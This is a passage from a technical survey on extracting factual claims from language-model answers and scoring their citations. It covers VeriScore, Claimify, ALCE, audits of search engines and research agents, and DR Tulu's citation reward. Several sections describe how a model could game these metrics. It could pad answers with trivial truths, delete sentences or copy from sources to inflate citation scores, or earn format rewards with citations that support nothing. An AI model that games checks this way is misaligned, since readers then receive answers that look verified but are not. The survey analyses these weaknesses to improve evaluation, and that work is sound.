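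Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. Their instructions were to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. The result shows that the extractor works as intended, but not that its claims lead to more accurate verdicts.

A checker can't always reach a verdict on a claim that passes the filter. When annotators compared 320 extracted claims with up to ten search results each, they found support for 55% and contradictions for 2.8%. The remaining 42% were inconclusive, mostly because the results didn't mention some part of the claim or the connection between its parts.

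### Ambiguous sentences and missing context

Metropolitansky and Larson's system, Claimify, adds a step for sentences with more than one reading. Their example is "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the surrounding text explains that Company A builds solar panels and Company B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence to state it clearly. If readers would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts. It discarded between 2.4% and 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model that ran it. This rule prevents the checker from refuting something the writer never meant, but it also means that a false claim in a discarded sentence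 is never checked.

Metropolitansky and Larson evaluated the extracted claims with three tests, using 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot.

A claim passes the entailment test if it must be true whenever the original sentence is true in its context. Claimify's claims passed 99.0% of the time, VeriScore's 99.2% and SAFE's 96.6%. A language model judged the claims, and it disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80 claims they labelled themselves.

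**Coverage.** The claims should include everything verifiable in the sentence and nothing else. An extractor given "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" should take the two numbers but not "iconic". Claimify captured 87.6% of the verifiable elements and VeriScore captured 56.1%. VeriScore was slightly better at leaving out unverifiable material, but it extracts little, which partly explains its high entailment score.

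**Decontextualization.** Metropolitansky and Larson ask whether a claim's missing context would change the verdict, whereas earlier researchers asked people whether the claim made sense alone. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles discusses John Smith's support for government regulation, and the extractor writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The claim makes sense alone, but a search might find Smith opposing regulation of healthcare, and the checker would wrongly refute it.

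The test takes a claim c and produces a version c_max with as much context as possible. It then searches for evidence on each and compares the results. It counts against the extractor if the verdicts differ, or if they match but the evidence for c doesn't support c_max. For example, a page about a building architect might be used to support "Miller has been described as an architect", when the original sentence was about Stephen Miller, the architect of an immigration policy.

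With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims had acceptable results, slightly more than the 78.2% to 78.4% for the three other extractors. Nearly a fifth of Claimify's claims still had a context problem. Removing the ambiguity step didn't significantly change these results, but it did worsen coverage. Metropolitansky and Larson didn't measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so the benefit of its most distinctive rule is still uncertain.

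### Claims in conversation

Conversation contains much more that a checker can't confirm. For *VISTA*, Lewis, Perrault and colleagues (2025) had three linguistics students label 888 claims from 140 conversations in which the assistant's replies came with a reference document. The VISTA system also extracts presuppositions, so "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" yields a claim about the speaker and one about embroidery.

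| Label | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable from the evidence supplied | 418 | 47.1% |
| Out of scope, such as opinions and personal experience | 227 | 25.6% |
| Lacking evidence | 213 | 24.0% |
| Abstention | 22 | 2.5% |
| Contradicted | 8 | 0.9% |

(The shares here follow from the counts; the paper prints slightly different percentages.)

The 213 claims that lacked evidence were factual, and a checker with a better document might settle many of them. The contradicted claims were also checkable, since they were checked and failed. The results therefore don't show that more than half of what an assistant says is beyond checking. The sample also isn't random, because Lewis and colleagues deliberately added conversations with abstentions and contradictions, which are rare in the source datasets.

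The labels distinguish cases that a single "unsupported" category would combine. FActScore would count an opinion, an unsupported fact and an admission of ignorance as equally bad. A developer who used it to compare assistants would penalise one for saying that it doesn't know, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this incentive leads models to guess.

### True fragments of a false answer

Suppose the model had swapped Curie's prizes and written that she won "in chemistry in 1903 and physics in 1911". The finer division in the first table would produce the same four fragments as before: a physics prize, a chemistry prize, a prize in 1903 and a prize in 1911. All four are true, so the false sentence would be scored as fully correct. The coarser division keeps each subject with its date, so checking its claims would reveal both errors.

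*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a biography that combines true facts about two men named Dick Hanley, one involved in American football and the other a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each fact for one of the two men, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100%, even though it doesn't describe a real person.

The part of an argument most likely to be wrong is often the connection between the facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris "solidified" his reputation as a leading martial artist by winning a karate championship in 1968. A checker could confirm the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. Similarly, a checker could confirm both A and B without learning whether "A because B" is true.

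*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad et al., 2026) measured this effect in medical answers. Annotators grouped 5,755 atomic claims, which physicians had labelled true or false, into 2,524 "snippets" that kept, for example, a diagnosis together with the findings behind it. Six language models then judged both the atomic claims and the snippets. They were scored by F1 on false claims, which combines the share of false claims that a checker catches with the share of its "false" verdicts that are right. All six models scored higher on the snippets, with GPT-5.4 rising from 0.321 to 0.431. The gain was largest where annotators had merged chains of causes and conditions.

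Some of that gain could have come from clearer wording, since the annotators also rewrote the snippets to stand alone. Iqbal and colleagues tested this by rewriting the atoms without grouping them. The rewriting accounted for 26% of the improvement on grouped claims, leaving about three-quarters to the grouping. But when software rather than people made the snippets, only GPT-5.4 improved significantly, and four of the other models did worse than they had on atoms. A weak checker may not be able to follow the reasoning that larger claims preserve.

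VISTA had a related problem with contradictions. "The assistant's brother lives out of town" and "The assistant's brother lives in the city" don't conflict if there are two brothers, and only the conversation shows that there is just one. In a test on 500 dialogues, GPT-5's F1 for detecting contradictions was 24.9 out of 100 when it judged extracted claims without the full conversation, and 86.1 with it. GPT-5 reached 89.1 with a simpler method, judging the dialogue without dividing it into claims.

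### Qualifiers and padding

Keeping the details together also creates a problem when only one of them is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." If an extractor shortens this to "France has a population of 64.5 million", the checker may compare it with a figure for another year or one that includes the overseas departments. If the extractor keeps the sentence whole and only the year is wrong, the whole claim scores zero.

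TriQua stores a core statement and attaches each qualifier separately. The checker takes the statement and its qualifiers together but marks which part is wrong. A claim with m qualifiers counts as m + 1 units. The French sentence has two qualifiers, so a wrong year would make one of its three units wrong.

Any score that counts claims gives writers a reason to add easy ones. Song and colleagues found that SAFE divided one text into claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so a writer can get four points for one fact.

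Precision alone, the share of claims that the evidence supports, also favours short answers. VeriScore therefore combines it with a measure of quantity. If S is the number of supported claims, C the number of all extracted claims, and K a target number, then

P = S/C

R = min(S/K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R)

Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims per response for each kind of prompt. If K = 5 and the Curie answer is divided the coarser way, three of its five claims are supported, so P, R and F1@K are all 0.6. An answer with only the sentence about her birth has perfect precision, but its F1@K is just 0.33. Adding five trivial truths to the original answer, such as "Warsaw is a city", raises precision to 0.8 and F1@K to 0.89, assuming the checker can confirm them. The two unsupported claims are still there, and the additions are of no use to the reader. The formula penalizes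 very short answers but rewards padding, because it has no term for how much a claim rules out or whether anyone needed to know it.

### How much the division matters

Recent studies suggest that occasional extraction errors have little effect on scores. *VetScore* (2026), which evaluates answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 passages that had been divided into claims. Eleven had problems, most of them minor. Correcting these problems changed the scores of the affected passages by an average of 0.07, or 0.006 when averaged over all 120.

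The choice of extraction model also mattered little in Iqbal and colleagues' study. Using six different models to make the snippets changed the average F1 by at most 0.019, while repeating the judgements on identical text changed F1 by 0.013. Changing the model that judged the snippets had a larger effect, 0.113. All six extraction models followed the same grouping instructions, though, and replacing atoms with snippets changed GPT-5.4's score by 0.11, so the rule for dividing the text mattered far more than the model that applied it.

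Researchers still disagree about whether to divide claims. Those in favor argue that a checker can miss one false part of a mostly true statement. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a medical claim with three parts, where strong evidence for two of them can lead a checker to overlook a contradiction of the third. Checking each part separately exposes the error, provided that one refuted part is enough to refute the whole claim. A majority vote would accept the claim because two of its three parts are true.

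*MiniCheck* (2024), however, reports that GPT-4's accuracy barely changed when it checked the parts separately, which cost two to four times as much. *Think Right, Not More* (2025), a study of numerical claims, found that splitting them into sub-questions lowered accuracy because some of the questions led the model away from the central fact.

Whether splitting a claim helps may depend on the evidence supplied with each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) reports that splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating the whole claim's evidence beside every part brought almost no benefit on that dataset and lowered F1 by 0.07 on another. A system that splits an answer into many parts therefore has to search for evidence for each one, which makes it more expensive to run.

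Scores may still be useful for ranking texts, even if their absolute values depend on how the text is divided. Liu and colleagues scored 157 biographies written by ChatGPT with TriQua, VeriScore and RefChecker, which reduces text to triples of subject, relation and object. Across five underlying language models, every method's scores had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with human scores. TriQua came closest to the human values, with an average error of about 8 percentage points. But the human scores were also shares of supported atomic facts, which favours any metric that counts small units. Human scores based on whole arguments might have ranked the methods differently.

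## Whether a cited source supports a claim

After an extractor has split an answer into claims, a checker can compare each claim with its cited source. *Attribution* links a piece of output to an identified source, and a claim has *citation support* if the cited source, as written, backs it.

### The "according to" test

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that later measures of citation quality build on. It applies to a claim s and to P, the part of a document or database that the system supplied with it:

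A claim s, understood as of time t, is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence.

The statement "According to the Nobel Prize website, Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867" passes the test. The time when a claim is made matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which mean something different each year. The hearer doesn't have to believe the source, because the test concerns only what the source says. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to other measures.

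The evaluator first has to restate the claim so that it makes sense out of context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, for example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". If nobody can tell what the sentence means, it fails. Rashkin and colleagues had annotators judge whether a sentence was understandable before they saw the source, since the source might help them guess what a vague sentence meant.

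The "generic hearer" also brings some background knowledge. One passage gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968, so the hearer has to subtract to find his age at the release. Another lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To conclude that "The full run-time of 'The Lord of the Rings' trilogy is 558 minutes", the hearer must add the numbers, know that these films make up the trilogy, and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Similarly, a page about Maria Skłodowska supports a claim about Marie Curie's birthplace only for readers who know that both names refer to the same person.

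Under the instructions, annotators had to assume nothing beyond the text and fail an output if any part of it was unsupported or misleadingly worded. They still accepted a passage as support for a claim about John Adams, although it mostly calls its subject "adams" and two of the researchers thought it might describe somebody else. Across four datasets, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 88% to 92% of the time, but annotators agreed with the researchers 78% and 86% of the time on the two datasets compared.

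Only 54.1% of the summaries that journalists wrote for their own news articles passed this test, compared with 99.4% of summaries from a system that copied whole sentences from the article. A developer who optimises for attribution alone will therefore favour copying.

### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) turns the test into two scores that software can compute. In its benchmark, ALCE, a model receives a question and 100-word passages from Wikipedia or the web, and must write an answer that cites the passages by number. An entailment model replaces the generic hearer. The function φ(P, s) is 1 if the entailment model classifies the passages P as entailing the sentence s, and 0 otherwise.

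*Citation recall* is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. A sentence s with a set of citations C scores 1 if C is not empty and φ(C, s) = 1, where the entailment model is given all the passages in C together.

*Citation precision* is the share of citations that contribute support. ALCE calls a citation c irrelevant if it can't support the sentence alone and the other citations can do so without it:

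φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1

A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation isn't irrelevant.

Suppose the model had added citations to its answer about Marie Curie, as follows.

| Sentence | Citations | Recall | Citations that score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | A page with the date and place | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Prizes | A page on the 1903 prize, a page on the 1911 prize, an irrelevant page | 1 | 2 of 3 |
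| Reputation | None | 0 | None to count |
| Lives | None | 0 | None to count |
| Whole answer | Four citations | 2/4 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% |

The page on the 1903 prize supports only part of the second sentence, but it counts because no other cited page supports the claim about physics. The same goes for the page on the 1911 prize. The third page doesn't count because it supports no part of the sentence.

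ALCE measures recall by sentence. A checker that used the coarser division into five claims would calculate recall as 3/5. The model could also raise its recall to 100% by deleting the last two sentences, even if the reader wanted them.

Gao and colleagues tested models on three sets of 1,000 questions. Given five passages per question, the March 2023 version of ChatGPT had a citation recall of 73.6% and a citation precision of 72.5% on ASQA, which consists of ambiguous factual questions. On ELI5, a collection of "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, its scores were 51.1% and 50.0%. GPT-4's recall was lower on both sets, at 68.5% and 44.0%. They also tried answering each ASQA question with the first two sentences of the top search result and citing that result. This method scored 98.7% on both citation measures, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared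 with 40.4% for ChatGPT. Citation scores therefore mean little without a separate measure of whether the answer addresses the question.

Later scores on the benchmark are not obviously better. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports 61.4% recall and 58.1% precision for Llama-3.1-70B, and 62.2% recall and 62.5% precision for Mixtral-8x22B. Both models date from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current systems. In the same experiment, a much smaller model trained for the task received Llama's answers without their citations and added its own. Its recall was lower than Llama's, at 54.8%, but its precision was higher, at 65.9%.

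### Partial support

ALCE's rule for irrelevant citations gives wrong results when sources overlap. Suppose the answer about Curie cited a second page on the 1903 prize instead of the irrelevant page. Neither 1903 page alone supports the whole sentence, and the remaining citations still support it if either page is removed, so ALCE counts both as irrelevant. Precision falls from 3/4 to 2/4, even though the new page is more useful than the one it replaced.

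Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, which arises because their entailment model outputs only yes or no and can't detect when a source supports part of a sentence. They tried using ChatGPT to detect partial support, with poor results. Human annotators agreed with ALCE on only 66% of the citations it labelled irrelevant.

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people decide whether each citation gave full, partial or no support. Their formula is

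precision = (F + P) / N

where N is the number of citations and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P counts the partial ones, but only where the citations together support the whole sentence and none of them does so alone. By this rule the answer with two pages on the 1903 prize scores 4/4. The condition on P can still seem harsh. If the page on the 1911 prize happened to mention both prizes, the pages on the 1903 prize would earn nothing.

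The choice of scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) scored the same models by ALCE's rules and by its own measure. In one setting, GPT-3.5 Turbo's precision was 39.5% under ALCE's rules and 72.3% under the paper's measure, while its recall hardly changed, at 23.7% and 26.1%.

### Audits of search engines and research agents

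ALCE supplies the passages, so it can't measure how well commercial products cite. In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to four search engines that write answers with citations. The queries included real Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford. Thirty-four annotators judged the answers.

| Engine (early 2023) | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) |
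|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

The average recall of 51.5% is the best-known result, but it is low largely because YouChat seldom cited anything. The other three engines average 65%. Recall was also higher for Google searches with a short answer (63.4%) than for the All Souls questions (44.3%), which rarely have an answer that an engine can copy from a page.

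Annotators found the engines with more precise citations less useful. The correlation was −0.96, though it rests on only four engines. Liu and colleagues suspect that copying from the cited pages explains this. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited. Its citations supported these statements, which didn't answer the question.

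These products have changed a great deal since 2023, and later audits have mostly replaced the annotators with language models. In medicine, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, which writes medical questions, collects models' answers and checks each statement against the sources in the answer. According to the preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), its verdicts matched the consensus of three US-licensed physicians 88% of the time. SourceCheckup reports the share of statements that at least one source supports, and the share of answers in which every statement has support. The second standard is much harder to meet, since an answer with ten statements, each with an independent 90% chance of support, would pass only 35% of the time. *When fluency outpaces provenance*,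 a commentary on health misinformation, summarises the audit's finding that working links did not guarantee fully supported answers, even from models with retrieval.

Research agents search the web in several rounds and write long reports with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audits research agents from OpenAI (GPT-5), You.com, Perplexity, Microsoft and Google, along with four ordinary search products. It splits each answer into statements and builds two tables, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first table records which sources each statement cites, and the second records which sources support it. Comparing the tables reveals citations that don't support their statements and statements that no listed source supports, whether the statement cites it or not.

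Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. For You.com's research agent, 74.6% of statements had no support in any source it listed. For Perplexity's agent, the figure was 97.5%.

The last figure is extreme enough to warrant a check of the method. GPT-5 judged about 80,000 comparisons, though it was also one of the systems tested. On 100 comparisons that two people also judged, its verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs, which would mean agreement on about 81 if "supported" and "unsupported" were equally common in both sets of verdicts. The software also failed to read about 15% of the web addresses, because of paywalls or missing pages, and those sources were excluded. A statement backed only by a paywalled article may therefore have counted as unsupported. These problems could shift the figures a good deal, but they probably can't turn a well-supported report into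 one with 97.5% unsupported statements.

The product, the questions, the judges and the definition of a statement all changed between this audit and the 2023 one, in which perplexity.ai scored 68.7%, so comparing the two figures doesn't show that citations got worse.

### Invented references

In ALCE, a model cites passages from a numbered list, so it has almost no opportunity to make up a source. A chatbot without retrieval writes references one token at a time, like the rest of its text, and can combine a plausible title with a real journal and authors who work in the field. The result reads like a genuine reference even when no such paper exists.

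Checking whether a source exists doesn't settle whether it supports the claim. *Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbots' answers about a urological condition, distinguishes four cases:

| | The source contains the information | The source lacks the information |
|---|---|---|
| The source is the one cited | Sound citation | Real source, invented content |
| The source is not the one cited | Wrong reference, but the link leads to the information | Invented source and content |

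In the bottom-left case, which is easy to overlook, the link opens a different page from the one named, but that page does contain the information. A checker that only compares titles would reject this citation even though it helps the reader. Testing only whether links open would let the top-right case through.

How often language models invent references depends heavily on how researchers run the test. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* asked chatbots for references on ten topics in neurocritical care, using a single prompt and no retrieval. The rate varied by topic, but one expert had chosen the topics, so the study treats the pattern as a hypothesis. It also notes that the chatbots weren't set up for best performance and that frequent updates could change the result. Audits like this one measure what models can recall about the literature,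 so they reveal little about products that search first and cite the pages they find. Those products more often cite a real page that doesn't support the claim than invent a source.

### Combined sources, absences and tables

Two pages were needed to support the sentence about the prizes, each for a separate part of it. Other claims follow only when sources are combined. Suppose one page gives Curie's birth year as 1867 and another dates the physics prize to 1903. Together they entail that she was 35 or 36 when she won it. To establish that she was 36, a reader would also need the month of her birth and the date of the award.

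ALCE can in principle handle claims that follow only from several sources together, because its entailment model reads all the cited passages at once. DeepTRACE checks each statement against one source at a time, so it counts none of the sources as supporting such a claim. SourceCheckup has the same limitation because it looks for at least one source that supports the statement on its own. Research agents are meant to combine sources, so audits that check sources separately may understate how well these agents perform.

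Every statement in a text can match its source even though the text as a whole is false, as in a biography that merged two men named Dick Hanley. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had annotators judge whole summaries.

Negative claims are difficult because sources rarely state what didn't happen. If a biography of Curie doesn't mention a visit to Brazil, that doesn't justify writing that, according to the biography, she never went there. An omission is evidence only if the source is presented as complete, as a list of laureates is. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher". The obvious proof would list the occupations of every president, which no short quotation can do.

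"No study has found that this drug causes liver damage" is harder still, because nobody has a complete list of studies. A systematic review can support a narrower claim: "A review that searched these databases up to March 2025 found no such study." If a model cites the review but leaves out the date and the databases, its claim is broader than the review supports. Menick and colleagues suggest that a second system could search for a counterexample, and that the claim could stand if it found none. The more thorough the search, the more credible the claim would then be.

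When a claim gives a number computed from a table, that number may not appear in the source. The Nobel records list Marie and Pierre Curie as each receiving a quarter of the 1903 physics prize. "The Curies received half of the prize" follows by addition, though neither entry contains the word "half". A reader can easily add two entries. But to check a claim about the average share of all laureates, the reader would need to know which of hundreds of entries the model included and what it did with them, and a citation to the table doesn't show either.

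Schreieder and colleagues found that 96% of the studies in their survey use text as the cited source, and few use tables or images. Rashkin and colleagues applied their test to sentences written from Wikipedia tables, and annotators agreed with each other about as much as they did on text. But the researchers had highlighted the relevant cells in advance, which made the task much easier.

### Support and truth

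If a web page wrongly gives Curie's birthplace as Kraków, a model that repeats the error and cites the page has perfect citation support. The same is true if the page was once correct but is now out of date. Two of ALCE's three question sets draw on a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, so an answer naming that year's office-holders would still get full marks today. Someone could also plant a false page for search engines to find. GopherCite, which Menick and colleagues built to back its answers with exact quotations, used whatever pages Google returned without screening out unreliable ones.

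Jokes, slogans and fiction cause similar problems. Asked "what does drinking red bull give you?", GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page that says, "Red Bull's slogan is 'it gives you wings'." Raters marked the answer as plausible and supported, though it is false. GopherCite also said that firemen burn down houses containing controversial books, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both questions come from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers on this benchmark to be supported and plausible, but only 22.2% to be truthful and informative.

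The "wings" example is debatable because the page attributes the wings to an advertising slogan, so a strict reader would reject "According to this page, drinking Red Bull gives you wings". GopherCite's raters were also instructed to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false. Stricter rating would have caught the wings answer, as it did when the model quoted a satirical article on palm reading.

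A deeper cause, according to Menick and colleagues, is that hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so a system that must quote a source has nothing to quote for the true answer. When the question was how much of the brain people use, pages debunking the 10% myth were available, and GopherCite answered correctly. Requiring a quotation for every answer therefore favours widely repeated falsehoods over truths too obvious for anyone to write down.

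An answer can also be right without adequate support. Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, studied systems that label claims as supported, refuted or undecided and submit evidence from text and tables. On average, four small trained models labelled 68.1% of 7,890 claims correctly, but they both chose the right label and submitted complete evidence for only 32.4%. Switching to a better source of evidence raised this joint score by 9.6 points but label accuracy by only 2.0. When the researchers kept the old labels and changed only the submitted evidence, the joint score still rose by 7.9 points. The evidence is scored against particular passages that annotators selected, so equally good evidence from elsewhere may be rejected. Still, a developer who saw only the joint score could easily conclude that the models had become much better at telling true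 claims from false ones.

Liu and colleagues defend attribution on the grounds that it is hard to establish whether a statement is true, but a citation lets readers look at the source and decide for themselves whether to trust it. On this view, attribution was never meant to guarantee truth. Instead of judging an opaque model, readers can judge a newspaper, a journal or a government office, which people have long experience of doing. Some readers do use citations this way. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, one doctor preferred Perplexity because it shows its sources.

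The reply works for Curie's birth date, where most readers can recognise the Nobel Prize website as a good source. It is weaker where readers lack the knowledge to judge the source. *When fluency outpaces provenance* notes that someone with a health question may have no access to the journal, or may not read its language. A reader who has the article must still decide whether it is up to date and whether its patients resemble them. Readers may also trust a claim because it cites a respected journal, without checking whether the article supports it.

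Checking sources one by one also can't reveal which sources the model left out. As Menick and colleagues point out, a study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several later studies failed to replicate it. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put debate questions to research agents, GPT-5's agent gave only one side in 54.7% of its answers, and Microsoft's in 94.8%. Even if a reliable source fully supported every statement in a one-sided answer, the reader would still get a false impression of the evidence.

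## Training models to cite evidence

Developers can train a model to cite better by fine-tuning it on well-cited answers or by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, so a person or a program has to judge how well hundreds of thousands of answers are cited.

### Human preferences as a reward

OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) was a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web through a text-only interface, saved short quotations and cited them in its answers. People compared pairs of answers to the same question and chose the one they preferred. OpenAI then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict these preferences and score new answers without human raters. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Evaluators preferred its answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and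 to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

Menick and colleagues took the same approach in 2022 with GopherCite, which shows an exact quotation beside each answer. They used their reward model for training and also to make GopherCite decline a question when even its best answer scored below a threshold.

Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual questions to be plausible and supported, and 67% of its answers to questions from ELI5. When it declined the third of questions it was least sure about, these figures rose to 90% and 80% for the remaining answers. Out of 100 factual questions, declining a third reduces the bad answers from 20 to about 7, but it also reduces the good answers from 80 to about 60. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a bad answer does.

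Human comparisons are slow to collect, and raters' preferences depend on style, length and apparent confidence as well as the quality of the evidence. Most newer systems use a language model as the judge and give it explicit criteria.

### How DR Tulu learns to write reports

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that searches both the web and scientific papers. The agent, first released in November 2025, has 8 billion parameters and started as Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba.

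At each step the agent takes one of four actions. *Think* writes out reasoning, *tool* runs a search or opens a page, *answer* produces the final report, and *cite* tags a passage of the report with the ID of the snippet that supports it. Each citation points to a short snippet, which a reader can check faster than a whole web page.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model to imitate about 16,000 transcripts of searches and answers, most of them written by GPT-5. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 9,000 questions. The model attempted each question eight times, and the training reinforced the attempts that scored above the average of the eight.

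Most of the score came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a particular question. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the report J = 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion, and each criterion had a weight w:

score = (sum of w · J over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)

Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote initial criteria from the results. These criteria applied throughout training. At every training step, GPT-4.1 also read the eight attempts, including what their searches had found, and proposed new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that only some attempts had found, and others penalised faults. The software then dropped any new criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same, since it couldn't separate better attempts from worse ones. It kept at most five of the rest per question, choosing those with the most varied scores.

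Searching first made the criteria more specific, meaning that they required particular facts. An example is "The response should mention benchmarks A and B" rather than "The response should discuss benchmarks", which a vague paragraph could satisfy. Of the criteria that a model wrote without searching, 22% were specific, compared with 56% of the initial search-based criteria and 52% of those added during training. Shao and colleagues also ran 500 steps of training with different fixed criteria, starting from an average benchmark score of 54.7. The average rose to 54.8 with a general instruction to reward thorough, factual and coherent reports, to 55.6 with criteria written without searching, and to 56.7 with search-based criteria. In a longer comparison, letting the criteria change during training added up to 2 points.

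### The citation reward

DR Tulu also earned a separate reward for its citations. The software extracts the claims from a report and looks up the snippets that each one cites. It first computes R_fmt, the share of distinct citation identifiers that match a snippet the agent retrieved. R_fmt is 0 if the report cites nothing.

The judge then gives each claim a recall score r. If the claim has citations, r is 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support from the cited snippets taken together. If it has none, the judge decides whether the claim needs a citation, and r is 0 if it does and 1 if it doesn't. The precision score p is 1 if the cited snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't, and a claim without citations gets p = 1. The two scores combine as

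F1 = 2rp / (r + p)

with F1 = 0 when both are 0. The final reward is

0.6 · (average F1 over all claims) + 0.4 · R_fmt

Suppose the model submits the answer about Marie Curie, and the software treats each sentence as one claim.

| Sentence | Citation | r | p | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | A snippet with the date and place | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prizes | A snippet on the 1903 prize only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
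| Reputation | None; the judge decides that it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lives | None; the judge decides that it doesn't need one | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 1 | 0.67 |

Both identifiers resolve, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. That is generous for an answer with only one fully documented sentence. The judge gave full marks to the claim about lives saved and lost, which no document could settle, because it treated the claim as a remark that needs no source. With the opposite verdict, the reward would have been 0.65.

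The precision score, p, has almost no effect except to raise the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67. Snippets that support a claim even partly are relevant to it, so p should be 1 whenever r is above 0, and when r is 0 the F1 is 0 whatever p is. The judge assesses a claim's snippets together, so an irrelevant citation beside a good one probably won't lower the score, whereas it would under ALCE. A report whose citations all resolve earns 0.4 even if none of them supports anything.

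Despite these gaps, DR Tulu's citations improved a great deal. On ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of 100 questions about scientific literature, citation precision rose from 65.3% after imitation to 90.5% after reinforcement learning, and recall rose from 51.6% to 71.6%. OpenAI's Deep Research, a commercial product, scored 77.4% on precision and 43.1% on recall. It cites whole web pages, which the evaluators had to download and convert to text, so failed downloads may explain some of its lost marks. A system from the Allen Institute for AI that runs Claude Sonnet through a fixed sequence of steps outperformed both systems, with 92.4% precision and 81.2% recall.

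DR Tulu's average score across four benchmarks of long reports rose from 53.9 to 65.6. Deep Research averaged 64.9, and the best earlier open agent averaged 50.0. DR Tulu leads other open agents partly because they cite nothing and so score zero for citations on ScholarQA-CS2.

### Training without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues also tested whether the citation reward caused these gains. They took the model at step 650 of reinforcement learning and trained two copies to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without. The copy trained with the reward averaged 60.6 on the four benchmarks, and the copy trained without it averaged 61.2. They concluded that the improvement comes from the rubric rather than the citation reward.

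This is good evidence about the overall quality of the reports, but much weaker evidence about citations. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps, so the comparison shows only that a model can keep citing well for another 650 steps without it. A model that never received the reward might not have learned to cite well. Both copies also kept a small reward for correct format, which encouraged them to include at least one citation. Citation precision and recall make up half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score, and the two copies scored nearly the same (86.7 without the reward and 86.4 with it), so neither copy's citations can have collapsed. But the researchers don't report the two citation measures separately, and each copy is a single run.

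The main training run, which lasted longer, suggests the opposite. The researchers switched the citation reward off at step 650 because it had stopped improving and its many calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. They switched it on again from step 3,350 to the end at step 4,000 because citation performance had dropped. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for two intermediate versions of the model.

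| Version of DR Tulu | Citation reward | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search tools | Not yet used | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitation | Not yet used | 65.3% | 51.6% |
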